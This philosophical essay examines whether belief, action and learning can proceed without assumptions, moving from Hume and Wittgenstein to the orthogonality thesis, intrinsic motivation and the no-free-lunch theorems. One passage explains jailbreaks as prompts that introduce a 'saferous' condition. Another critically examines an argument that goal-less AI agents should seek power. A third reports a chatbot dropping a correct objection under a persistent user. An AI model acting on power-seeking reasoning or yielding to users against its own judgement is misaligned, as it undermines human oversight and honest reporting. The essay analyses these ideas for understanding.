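David Hume thought that the sceptics had won the argument about reasons but had misjudged what people are like. In his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he used bread as an example. Bread has nourished him before, but it doesn't logically follow that the next loaf will, because there is no contradiction in supposing that it won't. If he argues from experience that similar foods have similar effects, he is already relying on the future to resemble the past, so his argument is circular.

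Hume concluded that people do not reach such expectations by argument. After seeing two things together often enough, they come to expect one when they see the other. He attributed this to custom, by which he meant a habit produced by repetition. (For Sextus, custom meant the practices of a community.) Hume pointed out that a child who has burnt a finger on a candle avoids the next flame. Anyone who thinks the child reasoned its way to this has to produce the reasoning, and an infant could hardly have used reasoning that is so hard to find. Animals learn from experience in much the same way.

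Hume agreed with the Stoics that human life would end if everyone really lived by Pyrrhonist principles. He saw no danger of this, because "nature is always too strong for principle". A sceptical argument may confuse people for a while, but they will still expect food to nourish them.

On Hume's account, custom produces beliefs, which are more vivid and forceful than ideas we merely imagine. He therefore shows how a person could have beliefs without drawing them from premises, not how a person could live without beliefs. The habit that produces these beliefs is an assumption, because it determines which of many possible futures Anna expects, but she need not represent it. Hume's account is about human beings and some animals. It explains why no healthy person stops making such inferences, but leaves open what a mind with different habits would do.

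### Hinges

In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein doubted that anyone should want reasons for the certainties on which inquiry rests. He wrote the notes that make up the book in the year and a half before his death in 1951, and his editors published them in 1969. He was responding to G. E. Moore, who had claimed to prove that there is an external world by holding up his hands and saying that he knew they were there. Wittgenstein thought "know" was the wrong word because, in normal circumstances, nothing Moore could offer as evidence is more certain than that he has two hands.

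Anna can doubt the loaf and check the date on its label. While she does so, she takes for granted that printed numbers do not rearrange themselves overnight and that the loaf existed yesterday. Wittgenstein compares such assumptions to hinges. If Anna doubted them too, she would have no way to check anything, and it is not clear that she would still be doubting the loaf in particular. Agrippa would call these assumptions bare assertions. Wittgenstein's answer is that we can weigh a bare assertion against its opposite only while holding something else fixed.

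Hinges can change over time, though. One of Wittgenstein's examples is the certainty that nobody has ever been to the moon, and astronauts first walked on it in 1969, the year *On Certainty* came out. He compared such certainties to a riverbed, which guides the water but can itself shift.

Philosophers have long disputed what hinges are, and the answer bears directly on whether they are premises. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock, in *Understanding Wittgenstein's On Certainty* (2004), argues that they are ways of acting. On this view, Anna's certainty that the floor exists consists in her walking across it, and the sentence "the floor exists" is only a philosopher's attempt to describe that certainty. Wittgenstein wrote that acting lies at the bottom of our practices with language, and he called this certainty something animal. But he also repeatedly called hinges propositions, and they seem to stand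 in logical relations to other propositions. "This is a loaf" implies "there are physical objects", and it is hard to see how a way of acting could follow from a sentence.

Duncan Pritchard, in *Epistemic Angst* (2015), accepts that hinges have propositional content but denies that people believe them in the sense of "belief" that matters for knowledge. He thinks particular hinges reflect a general commitment that one is not radically mistaken about everything. He argues that because nobody arrives at this commitment by weighing reasons, nobody can gain or lose it by inference from ordinary beliefs. Annalisa Coliva, in *Extended Rationality* (2015), also treats hinges as propositions. She holds that seeing a loaf justifies believing it is there only if one assumes that material objects exist. She thinks this assumption has no justification of its own but is still rational, because the practice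 of forming beliefs on evidence could not exist without it.

On Moyal-Sharrock's view, hinges are assumptions but not premises, because people do not reason from them. On the other two views, hinges are more like premises, though many people never put them into words. Moyal-Sharrock seems closer to right about toddlers, who reach for bread long before they could understand the sentence "there are material objects". Adults can state some of their hinges and even give them up, as the moon landing shows. So the same certainty may start as a way of acting and become a premise once somebody has a reason to question it.

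### Trust without evidence

Coliva holds that hinges are rational although nothing justifies them. In *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004), Crispin Wright proposes entitlement, a kind of justification that requires no evidence and no work. In one version of his account, a person who wants to find something out is entitled to trust a presupposition of her inquiry if she has no sufficient reason to think it false and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

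When Anna inspects the loaf for mould, she presupposes that her eyes are working, and she has no reason to doubt it. She could have them tested, but then she would presuppose that the optician's chart is accurate and that she hears the results correctly. So she may trust her eyes and inspect the loaf. Wright thus uses Agrippa's regress as part of the case for trust, because if checking never ends, a person cannot be at fault for acting before it is finished.

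Several philosophers, including Carrie Jenkins in 2007, have objected that this is the wrong kind of reason. Wright's argument may show that trusting her eyes is sensible for Anna, given that she wants to know about the loaf, but it does not raise the probability that her eyes work. If someone offered her a large sum to believe that the moon is hollow, she would have a practical reason to believe it but no better grounds for thinking it true. Wright himself raised a related worry, which he called leaching. If nothing but trust supports the presupposition, the risk that it is false seems to carry over to everything that depends on it.

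The objection is serious for anyone who wants to refute a sceptic. It does less damage for action, because a person deciding whether to eat needs a practical reason, and those who raise the objection accept that she has one. But Anna has that reason only because she already wants to know whether her lunch is safe, so entitlement gives no guidance to an agent that wants nothing.

### Examining a mind with itself

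In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky examines the assumptions he already reasons with. He asks why he expects the sun to rise, and then why he trusts the past as a guide to the future, or Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. Each answer leads to another question. He would like a justification that starts from scratch, but he does not expect to see one, because a mind with no assumptions could learn no more than a rock could. Even a correct explanation of why the universe is simple would need a listener who already draws inferences, which is the same problem that Carroll's Tortoise raised.

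Yudkowsky proposes to treat "should I trust my brain?" much like any other deep question, rather than placing some assumptions beyond question. He asks how well his brain works, and on which problems. Evolution shaped it for life on the savanna, which is a reason to doubt its mathematics, but evolution would also have removed brains that were hopeless at learning. He uses his brain to examine itself because he has nothing else to use. If a principle fails, he changes it and looks at everything again with the improved set. He compares this with how people lose their religion. They notice, while still believing, that their prayers go unanswered, without first emptying their minds of all belief to evaluate their faith from outside.

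Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, described a similar situation in 1932 with a comparison that W. V. Quine later made famous. We are like sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Anna can test her memory against her diary on Monday and her diary against her bank statements on Tuesday, but if she threw out all three at once, she could not find out which of them was right.

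This looks like the circle again to a follower of Agrippa, and Yudkowsky admits that his justifications go around in a loop. He distinguishes his loop from ordinary circular logic with the example of a sheet of paper on which is written "Everything on this sheet is true, and a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams." If believing the sheet were a way to learn things, a person could learn the mass of a helium atom in a closed room. But helium atoms had no influence on what is written on the sheet, so it could be right only by coincidence. A brain shaped by evolution and experience has at least had contact with what it represents.

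Philosophers draw a related distinction between premise-circular arguments, which include their conclusion among their premises, and rule-circular arguments, which use a rule to argue that the same rule is reliable. "Induction has usually worked, so it will probably work next time" is rule-circular. Unlike the sheet of paper, this reasoning could have reached the opposite conclusion, because if induction had usually failed, an inductive reasoner would have to conclude that it will probably fail again.

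Passing this test is not very impressive, because a mind with the opposite habit can pass it too. Yudkowsky imagines beings who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a method that never works, they answer that it has never worked before, so they expect it to work next time.

The lever example tests this reply. Suppose left has paid in 90 of 100 rounds. An inductive player uses Laplace's rule, gives left a probability of (90 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.89, and pulls left. An anti-inductive player swaps the counts, gives left (10 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.11, and pulls right. Suppose also that each player has pulled that same lever in every round so far, and now applies its own rule to its own record of wins and losses.

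| | Inductive player | Anti-inductive player |
|---|---|---|
| Lever | left | right |
| Wins in 100 rounds | 90 | 10 |
| Own estimate of the chance of winning next | 91/102, about 0.89 | 91/102, about 0.89 |

The anti-inductive player has lost 90 times and is exactly as confident as its rival. Its record won't change its mind, because each further loss makes it more confident. Telling it that evolution has removed creatures like it won't help either, because it will infer that their luck is about to turn. So if a justification has to convince every possible mind, Yudkowsky's loop does not provide one. He accepts this, and writes that the aim is to win, not to defeat an imaginary philosopher in argument. But the anti-inductive player also wants to win, and its own reasoning tells it to expect to win soon.

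Betting on the colour that has come up less often is sometimes right. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an urn starts with 10 red and 10 white balls, and drawn balls are not replaced. After 3 red and 6 white draws, 7 of the remaining 11 balls are red, so the chance of drawing red next is 7/11. Laplace's rule would give only 4/11.

A mind could take this habit only so far and still act. The levers have stayed in place for 100 rounds, so a thoroughly anti-inductive player should expect them to have moved. Its arm has always gone where the player sent it, so the player should now expect it to go somewhere else. The player has remembered the score correctly so far, so it should stop trusting its memory. Such a player could not carry out its plan of pulling right, or remember why it had that plan. To keep playing, even at a loss, it has to expect nearly everything except the levers' payouts to stay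 stable, or be built in a way that relies on that stability.

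## Can an agent act without being given a goal?

The anti-inductive player had terrible beliefs about the levers, but it wanted tokens. The reverse case is an agent that believes only true things and wants nothing. By step 2 of the argument, it has no reason to pull either lever, however much it knows.

### A map that ranks nothing

Hume defended a general version of this view in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that reason has two uses, working out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovering causes and effects. Arithmetic alone doesn't move anyone to act, since a merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. Knowledge of causes and effects isn't enough either, because someone indifferent to both a cause and its effect has no reason to care that they are connected.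 Hume concluded that the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and that reason only directs it.

Suppose the keeper of a sluice gate has a perfect map of what each setting will do.

- Gate open: the meadow floods, the hay rots and the frogs breed.
- Gate half open: some of the hay survives and a few frogs breed.
- Gate shut: all the hay survives and the frogs die.

A farmer and a frog-lover with this map agree on every fact, but the farmer shuts the gate and the frog-lover opens it. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to rank three outcomes without ties, and the map is consistent with all six. Adding detail doesn't rule any of them out. "The farmer will go bankrupt if the hay rots" counts against opening the gate only for a keeper who minds what happens to the farmer. Hume later made the same point, that facts cannot motivate anyone if they excite neither desire nor aversion.

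Hume would say that a goal is not a premise. He thought a passion, like being over five feet tall, does not represent anything, so it cannot be true or false. A person who longs for a fruit because she thinks it is delicious loses the longing when someone convinces her that it isn't. Her belief about the fruit was a false premise, but on this view her liking for delicious things was not a premise at all, and no fact about the fruit could refute it. Her liking was still an assumption in the broad sense, because it shaped what she did and she had not derived it from evidence.

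Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* applies a similar analysis to a machine. Its example is a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that acts to produce as many paperclips as possible. The only questions it has to answer are factual, such as how many paperclips a given policy would produce and which policies would produce a lot. It does not need to believe that paperclips are good, but it does need a mechanism that carries out the policy with the highest count, which is another example of what Yudkowsky calls a dynamic. If an engineer rewired that mechanism to carry out the policy with the lowest count, the system would avoid paperclips without changing any of its beliefs about the world.

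Some philosophers reject Hume's account and think that a sincere moral judgement moves the person who makes it, at least a little, even without a separate desire. Hume's followers usually reply that such a person already wanted to do the right thing. They point to people with severe depression, who may still judge that they ought to help a friend but feel no motivation to do it.

### Picking

Hume's account implies that an indifferent agent has no motive to prefer one option, but the agent may still act. The traditional example of indifference is Buridan's ass, a hungry ass that stands exactly between two identical piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to go to either. It is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, who believed that a person facing two equally good options could only wait until circumstances changed. Buridan never mentioned an ass, and later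 writers used it to mock him.

Real people seldom have this problem. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. According to Sunstein's summary in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and they pick when they are indifferent and take something anyway. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* (1985) gives the example of a guest who may take one sweet from a bowl of sweets that look identical. If choosing requires a reason, the guest cannot choose a sweet, but she can easily pick one. Leibniz denied that people ever pick, because he thought that perceptions too faint to notice always incline them towards one option.

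Tossing a coin does not remove the need to pick, because someone has to decide whether heads means the left pile or the right one. A second coin could settle that, but someone would have to assign its sides too. Eventually a person has to pick an assignment, or a machine has to have one wired in. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, therefore distinguishes picking from randomising, and adds two more methods for when reasons run out, which he calls deferring and judging.

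Even wiring cannot guarantee a prompt decision. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued in 1984 that, under certain assumptions about continuity, no mechanism can always turn a continuously varying input, such as the ass's distance from the hay, into a yes or no within a fixed time. Circuit designers accept this because long delays are extremely rare.

Picking shows that an agent can take one option over another without a reason for preferring it. Picking can also follow a pattern, as in a program that always takes the first of several tied items on a list. But picking usually happens within a larger purpose. Ullmann-Margalit's guest prefers one sweet to none, and the ass prefers either pile to starving. Without that preference, the guest would have no reason to reach into the bowl. She might still do it, but her action would not be purposeful.

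An agent without goals also differs from the guest in that it has made no judgement about the sweets, whereas she judges them equally good. Suppose a woman cannot compare a job in Lisbon with a job in Oslo. If she were indifferent between them, an extra €100 a year for the Lisbon job would make her prefer it. But the offers are so different that even with the extra €100, she still can't say which is better. Now suppose she holds the Lisbon offer with the extra €100 and settles each decision by tossing a coin.

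1. Someone lets her swap it for Oslo. She does so with probability ½.
2. If she has Oslo, someone lets her swap it for the original Lisbon offer without the €100. She does so with probability ½.

One time in four, she ends up back in the job she started with, for €100 a year less. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that systematically randomising between options a person cannot compare may lead to a chain of such losses. She can avoid them by deliberately selecting one option. Randomising between options of equal value does not cause such losses.

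The job-seeker is a better model for an agent without goals than one that rates every outcome equal, because rating outcomes equal is already a way of ranking them. But the swaps leave her worse off only because she wants money. An agent that wants nothing can lose €100 a year without being worse off by its own standards, so the risk of such losses gives it no reason to avoid randomising.

### Could an agent discover what to want?

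An agent that starts with no goal could perhaps find one, if some things are worth having regardless of what anyone wants. Much of the recent argument about this concerns the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake.

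In *orthogonality thesis seems wrong*, one contributor attacked the orthogonality thesis by claiming that a general AI would not assume that there are no objective values. The argument has four steps.

1. The orthogonality thesis assumes that objective values do not exist.
2. Nobody has shown this. People once had no evidence of black swans either, and to infer that something is absent because nobody has found it is an argument from ignorance.
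3. A general AI would notice the mistake and treat objective values as possible.
4. So it would not simply go on pursuing whatever goal it started with.

The second step is reasonable, and the third may be too. Commenters mostly attacked the first, replying that the thesis is about which goals an agent can have, not which values exist. Even if there were objective values, an agent could know about them and ignore them, much as a person can know about a law and break it. Arbital likewise presents the thesis as a description of possible designs, and denies that it implies all moralities are equally unjustified.

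Stuart Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that anyone who rejects the thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient real-world system could pursue. They must also believe that a society with a million years, huge resources and a strong incentive to design such a system would fail, as would evolution and every possible scheme of training by reward. These are very strong claims for an ordinary goal such as making paperclips. Armstrong excludes some goals from his version of the thesis, such as wanting to be much less efficient, because a highly intelligent agent that pursued them for long would probably become less intelligent.

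To reach step 4, the critic must also claim that any mind that understands what is valuable will be motivated by it. Arbital calls this universalist moral internalism. Suppose a paperclip maximiser predicts very accurately what people will say about goodness but goes on making paperclips. A defender of the claim can insist that the machine does not truly understand goodness. But if this supposed lack of understanding never causes a wrong prediction or a failed plan, the disagreement is about the word "understand", and the machine behaves the same either way.

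Someone could instead build an agent to look for values. A commenter in *god vs ai scientifically* imagines an AI whose goal is defined by a letter on Mount Everest that it has not read. Finding the letter would matter a great deal to such an agent. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* similarly distinguishes a complete goal, such as producing paperclips, from a goal that describes something in the world whose details the agent has to discover. An agent with the second kind of goal has a good reason to investigate, but only because it already has that goal, which in the Everest example is to do whatever the letter says.

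### Keeping options open

A commenter on *Alignment is not intelligent* pointed out that the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover agents that have no goals. DL, who wrote the post, argues that such an agent would still have something sensible to do. It has no preferences now but might have some later, so it should prepare for as many preferences as possible, which DL thinks amounts to seeking power. The post reproduces a conversation in which the chatbot Claude makes the obvious objection that caring about one's future preferences is already a goal, but later withdraws it. This is not much evidence for DL's argument, since chatbots often agree with persistent users.

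In the comments, DL challenges this objection with an agent that wants only to make cups. It knows that on New Year's Eve somebody will change its goal to making paperclips. The only thing it can do is start a paperclip factory, which takes six hours to begin production, and DL asks when it should do so. DL reports that two chatbots answered 18:00 on New Year's Eve, so that the paperclips would arrive in time for the new goal, and that a third answered midnight. DL's opponent had answered that the agent doesn't care. If its program compares options only by the number of cups, every starting time scores the same and the agent has to pick. An agent that prepares for its new goal must already want something besides cups, such as success at whatever it will be trying to do.

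DL also gives the example of an airline passenger who accepts free checked baggage before having anything to put in it. This seems sensible because the passenger already wants to be comfortable and well equipped, and the allowance might help. An agent with no goals has no such background wants. To prefer keeping its options open, it would need at least the following assumptions.

- What it will want later, or what turns out to be valuable, matters to what it should do now.
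- It will find out which values are right, and will act on them when it does.
- It can tell which actions keep options open, which requires knowledge of how the world works.
- It can weigh different possible values against each other.

The objection from symmetry applies to the last assumption. Pascal's wager is the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and a standard reply is that there could instead be a god who rewards only unbelievers. Similarly, each possible value has an opposite, under which good outcomes are bad and bad outcomes are good. Suppose an agent can lock in outcome X or outcome Y. Under one possible value, X is worth 1 and Y is worth −1, and under the opposite value the numbers are reversed. If both values are equally likely, locking in X has an expected value of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and so does locking in Y.

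DL argues in *god vs ai scientifically* that the case for power remains after all the wagers and counter-wagers cancel out. This is partly right. If the agent can wait, learn which value is correct and then choose, it gets 1 either way, so waiting beats committing to one value now, even though the two values are exact opposites. But a value can also concern how an agent behaves along the way, and a third value might condemn hesitation whatever the agent finally does.

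| | X is good | Y is good | Hesitation is bad | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock in X | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lock in Y | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If the agent gives all three values equal weight, its options tie. If it gives more weight to the value that condemns hesitation, it should lock in an outcome at once. Adding a fourth value that rewards hesitation itself makes waiting the best option again. So symmetry does not refute the case for keeping options open, but the case depends on which values the agent considers and how much weight it gives each. The agent cannot derive those weights from total uncertainty about values. The stakes must also be measured on a common scale, as commenters on the wager pointed out. If one value's stakes were a thousand times larger than the others', that value alone would determine the best option.

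None of this undermines the more familiar claim, which Armstrong accepts, that agents with very different goals tend to find power and resources useful. That claim is about agents that already have a goal, and it is easy to see how money or influence would help with most goals. But even for these agents, the commenter who rejected the wager pointed out that pursuing power takes effort they could spend on the goal itself.

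### Norms that come with acting

Constitutivists think goals could come from acting itself. They hold that anyone who acts is already committed to certain norms, because following or aiming at them is part of what acting is. They usually compare acting to playing chess. Someone who moves the pieces without trying to checkmate anyone isn't playing chess, so playing itself gives a player a reason to protect her king.

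Christine Korsgaard, in *Self-Constitution* (2009), distinguishes an action from a mere movement. If a person's strongest impulse simply moves her arm, the movement is not her action. To act, she has to govern her impulses by a principle. Korsgaard argues that this commits anyone who acts to Kant's categorical imperative, which requires acting only on principles that one could will everybody to follow. J. David Velleman's account of action is less demanding. He thinks that action aims at self-understanding, so people tend to do what would make sense to them given how they see themselves.

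Alan Gewirth made an older argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Armstrong mentions it because others have used it to predict that intelligent machines would behave morally. Gewirth argues that an agent regards its purpose as good and needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose, so it must claim a right to them. Consistency then requires it to grant the same right to every other agent. The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful, since a burglar can need a dark street without believing he has a right to one.

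David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) raises an objection that applies even if a constitutivist has correctly described what agency involves. A "shmagent" would do much the same things as an agent but lack the aim that supposedly makes something an agent. Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent instead of a shmagent. Similarly, if a bored chess player is told that he isn't playing chess unless he tries for checkmate, he can answer that he is happy to play something else.

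Luca Ferrero replied in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) that agency differs from chess because no one can step outside it to question it. A bored chess player can consider, as an agent, whether to keep playing. But a person who asks whether she should be an agent is already exercising agency, because she is weighing reasons. Enoch answered that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to play it well.

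Ferrero's reply seems to work against a person who raises the question, but it does not apply to something that never raises it. The device that pulls whichever lever won last is at most a shmagent, yet it still collects tokens on a streaky machine. If constitutivism is right, purposeful action brings some norms with it, which supports the argument about premises. But Velleman's aim is too general to settle much, since it makes sense for a player who sees herself as a token collector to pull left and for one who sees herself as a vandal to kick the machine.

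### Curiosity, empowerment and variety

Machine learning researchers have built agents that act without a task. They usually train an agent with a reward signal, such as points in a game. In work on intrinsic motivation, they replace or supplement this signal with a reward that depends on the agent's relation to its surroundings.

One such reward is curiosity, which researchers often define as prediction error. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is larger the further the prediction is from what happens. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents this way in 54 environments without any reward from the task. The agents did surprisingly well at many video games, probably in part because of how people design them. Losing a life sends the player back to the familiar start, while making progress leads to new scenes.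 Curiosity does much worse in other settings. In a maze with a television that showed unpredictable images, an agent that could change the channel learned to reach the goal much more slowly because the television kept surprising it.

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later observe. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. For a single step, the formula is

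empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, S is what its sensors register afterwards, and p(a) is the probability that it takes action a. The mutual information I(A; S) is the average number of bits one learns about A by seeing S. To find the maximum, we choose the action probabilities that make I(A; S) largest.

In the lever example, let A be the lever pulled and let S be the result, either a token or an empty tray. If left always gives a token and right never does, the player can bring about either result, so empowerment is 1 bit. If left gives a token 70 per cent of the time and right gives one in the other rounds, the formula gives 1 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.12 bits. The figure is the same if left gives a token 30 per cent of the time, since the player's influence over the tray does not depend on which lever is better. If both levers always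 give a token, empowerment is zero, because the player cannot affect the result. An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore choose a machine where it can influence the result, and so can lose, over one that always gives a token.

So the formula does rank situations, and it does so only after a designer has made several choices.

- **Sensors.** If S also records which lever the agent pulled, every machine has an empowerment of 1 bit, and the differences between them vanish.
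- **Actions.** If the agent can only pull left, every machine has an empowerment of zero.
- **Horizon.** If a pull affects only the tray two rounds later, a one-step calculation misses the effect.
- **Model.** The calculation needs the probability of each observation after each action, so the agent has to know these or learn them.
- **Direction.** Someone has to make the agent seek high empowerment. The same formula could just as well drive an agent that avoids it.

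A third approach rewards variety in behaviour. The agent maximises the entropy of its future paths, which is highest when many paths are possible and all are equally likely. Suppose one door leads to a room with four exits and another to a room with one. The agent makes all five paths equally likely, so it takes the first door with probability 4/5, rather than the 1/2 it would get by tossing a fair coin at the doors. Maximising randomness over whole paths can therefore make the agent prefer one option at a single step.

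Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, used this principle in simulations. Their agents sought food and balanced a pole without any reward. An agent that runs out of energy can no longer move, so it eats to keep its other paths open. The researchers had made starvation a state with no further variety. If they had counted it as offering as many paths as any other state, the agent would have had no reason to eat.

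## Can anything be learned from data without an assumption?

An agent that seeks food or influence must learn what its actions lead to. Step 3 of the argument implies that it cannot do this by observation alone. Hume's bread example made that plausible. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs generalise from examples, has a proof of it that requires little more than counting.

### The counting proof

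Ebtekar and colleagues consider a learner trying to discover a function, a rule that assigns one output to each input. There are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs.

1. Each of the n − m unseen inputs could have any of the k outputs, in any combination. So kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations.
2. Choose one unseen input and fix its output at some value. The other n − m − 1 unseen inputs can still have any output, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of the fitting functions have the chosen value there.
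3. This number is the same for every value. Each possible output at the unseen input therefore belongs to equally many of the functions that fit.

Any prediction the learner makes is right for 1/k of these functions, so it does no better than a uniformly random guess. Processing the data more cleverly does not help, because all of these functions produce the same data.

In the paper's example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to predict what 0 gives. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit these observations, with about 15 quintillion for each of the 19 possible answers. Most people would answer 0, but no more of these functions give 0 than give any other answer.

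Most of these functions follow no recognisable pattern, but some do. Compare these two:

- f₁(x) = x
- f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), modulo 19

"Modulo 19" means dividing by 19 and keeping the remainder. When x is 4, 8 or 11, one of the brackets is zero, so f₂ gives the same output as f₁. When x is 0, the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, which leaves a remainder of 9, so the two functions disagree there, as they do at all 16 unseen inputs.

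Statisticians have a reason to distrust f₂. It belongs to the family of functions a₃x³ + a₂x² + a₁x + a₀, which has 19⁴ = 130,321 members. A family that large can fit almost any three observations, so a good fit is weak evidence about the outputs at other inputs. (Fitting the data well but failing on new cases is called overfitting.) Here, 19 members fit the observations, and each gives a different output at 0. The family a₁x + a₀ has only 19² = 361 members, and f₁ is the only one that fits.

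But f₂ also belongs to a small family, x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which has 361 members. Again, only f₂ fits. Ebtekar and colleagues took this family's first two terms from f₂ after seeing the data, which looks like cheating. However, someone who had started with the family would have arrived at f₂ from the outputs at 4 and 8 alone, and would then have correctly predicted the output at 11. In learning theory, a small family is recommended to avoid overfitting, but the theory does not specify which small family contains a good approximation to the truth. Preferring low powers of x is not reliable either. It fails badly on the function that gives 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest, which most people would also call simple.

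### What a uniform prior assumes

A learner could try to avoid favoring any function by giving them all the same prior probability. Bayes's rule then eliminates the functions that do not fit the observations and leaves the others equally probable. The probability that 0 gives 0 stays at 1/19, as it was before the observations. Even if the learner had seen 18 of the 19 inputs and each had given itself as output, the probability that the last input does the same would still be 1/19.

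Testing hypotheses does not solve the problem. Suppose a researcher holds back the outputs at inputs 1 and 2, picks a function at random from those that fit the other three observations, and checks it against the two outputs she held back. It passes with probability 1/361. She can keep drawing functions until one passes, but that function still has only a 1/19 chance of being right at each of the remaining 14 inputs.

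A player at the levers who gives every possible order of payouts the same probability is in effect certain that a fair coin decides each round. Before playing 100 rounds, she thinks the chance of left paying at least 90 times is about 1 in 65 quadrillion. If left pays 90 times in a row, she still gives it a probability of one half in the next round. Her certainty that the past is no guide to the future is itself an assumption. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, by Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald, cites a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described a world that fits this prior as one "in which learning is impossible".

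The counting proof shows that a learner who treats all functions alike learns nothing about unseen cases. It does not rule out learning from data, but it does mean that any learner who generalises must favour some functions over others.

### From Hume to Wolpert

Hume's argument about bread concerned whether the future will resemble the past. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that even someone sure of this resemblance would not know what to predict. He called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every green emerald examined before that date is therefore also grue. If all emeralds are green, those first examined after the date will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue.

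Goodman argued that "grue" isn't artificial just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the colours, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". The function f₂ poses the same puzzle with numbers. As *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) puts it, we have to choose the respects in which the future resembles the past, and induction does not certify that choice.

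Ebtekar and colleagues apply the riddle to AI safety. They call a response "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training, a system trained on safe responses has also been trained on saferous ones, and the difference appears only when the system is in use. They suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its rules, work by introducing a condition of this kind.

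In machine learning, the idea that a program needs a bias to generalise goes back at least to a 1980 report by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. David Wolpert published the best-known theorems on the subject, called the "no free lunch" theorems, in 1996. He credits the name to David Haussler. Wolpert counted only errors on inputs that were not in the training data, to separate generalising from remembering.

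Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three days there are eight possible histories. The table compares two methods that both begin by predicting T. One then predicts that each day will be like the day before, and the other predicts that it will be different.

| What happens | Errors if predicting the same as yesterday | Errors if predicting the opposite |
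|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each of the 128 possible prediction methods in this setting makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories, and three errors in one history.

In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search, such as finding the lowest point of a landscape by checking one place at a time. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert compares a searcher who moves downhill with one who moves uphill. On average over all possible landscapes, the uphill searcher is just as good at finding low points. This seems absurd because we imagine landscapes with slopes, whereas in most of the landscapes the theorem covers, the height of one place is unrelated to the height of the next.

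Wolpert's other example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the data, tests each method on it and keeps the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. Suppose the candidates in the 19-value example are "the output equals the input" and "the output is always 4", and the researcher holds back the outputs at 8 and 11. Cross-validation selects the first rule, which predicts that 0 gives 0. Anti-cross-validation selects the second, which predicts that 0 gives 4. Each prediction is right for the same number of the functions that fit, about 15 quintillion. Wolpert grants that it is hard to construct a case where anti-cross-validation does better, and that hardly any scientist would use it. He concludes that scientists share an assumption that favours cross-validation, although nobody has stated it precisely.

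### Why past success is not enough

Perhaps a learner could get its bias from experience. Simple rules have worked in many earlier problems, so it seems reasonable to expect them to work in the next one. Yudkowsky appeals to past success in a similar way when he points out that evolution would have removed brains that were hopeless at learning.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting proof also applies to this kind of learning, which researchers call meta-learning. Each complete problem now counts as one observation. Suppose a player will face 12 lever machines, each with a lamp that is either lit or dark. On any one machine, the lever that pays depends only on the lamp, so there are four possible rules:

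- Left always pays.
- Right always pays.
- Left pays when the lamp is lit, and right pays when it is dark.
- Right pays when the lamp is lit, and left pays when it is dark.

The player has worked out the complete rule for each of nine machines, and left always pays on all of them. Each of the other three machines could follow any of four rules, which gives 4³ = 64 combinations. Each rule, including "left always pays", holds on the tenth machine in 16 of these, so knowing the first nine has not made any rule more common among the remaining possibilities.

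The player may reply that a bias that has worked for nine machines will probably work for the tenth, but this expectation is itself a bias about sequences of machines. She could try to justify it with her experience of earlier sequences, but the same count would apply to those. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* makes the related point that any method for deciding whether a method is adequate is itself a method that someone has to choose.

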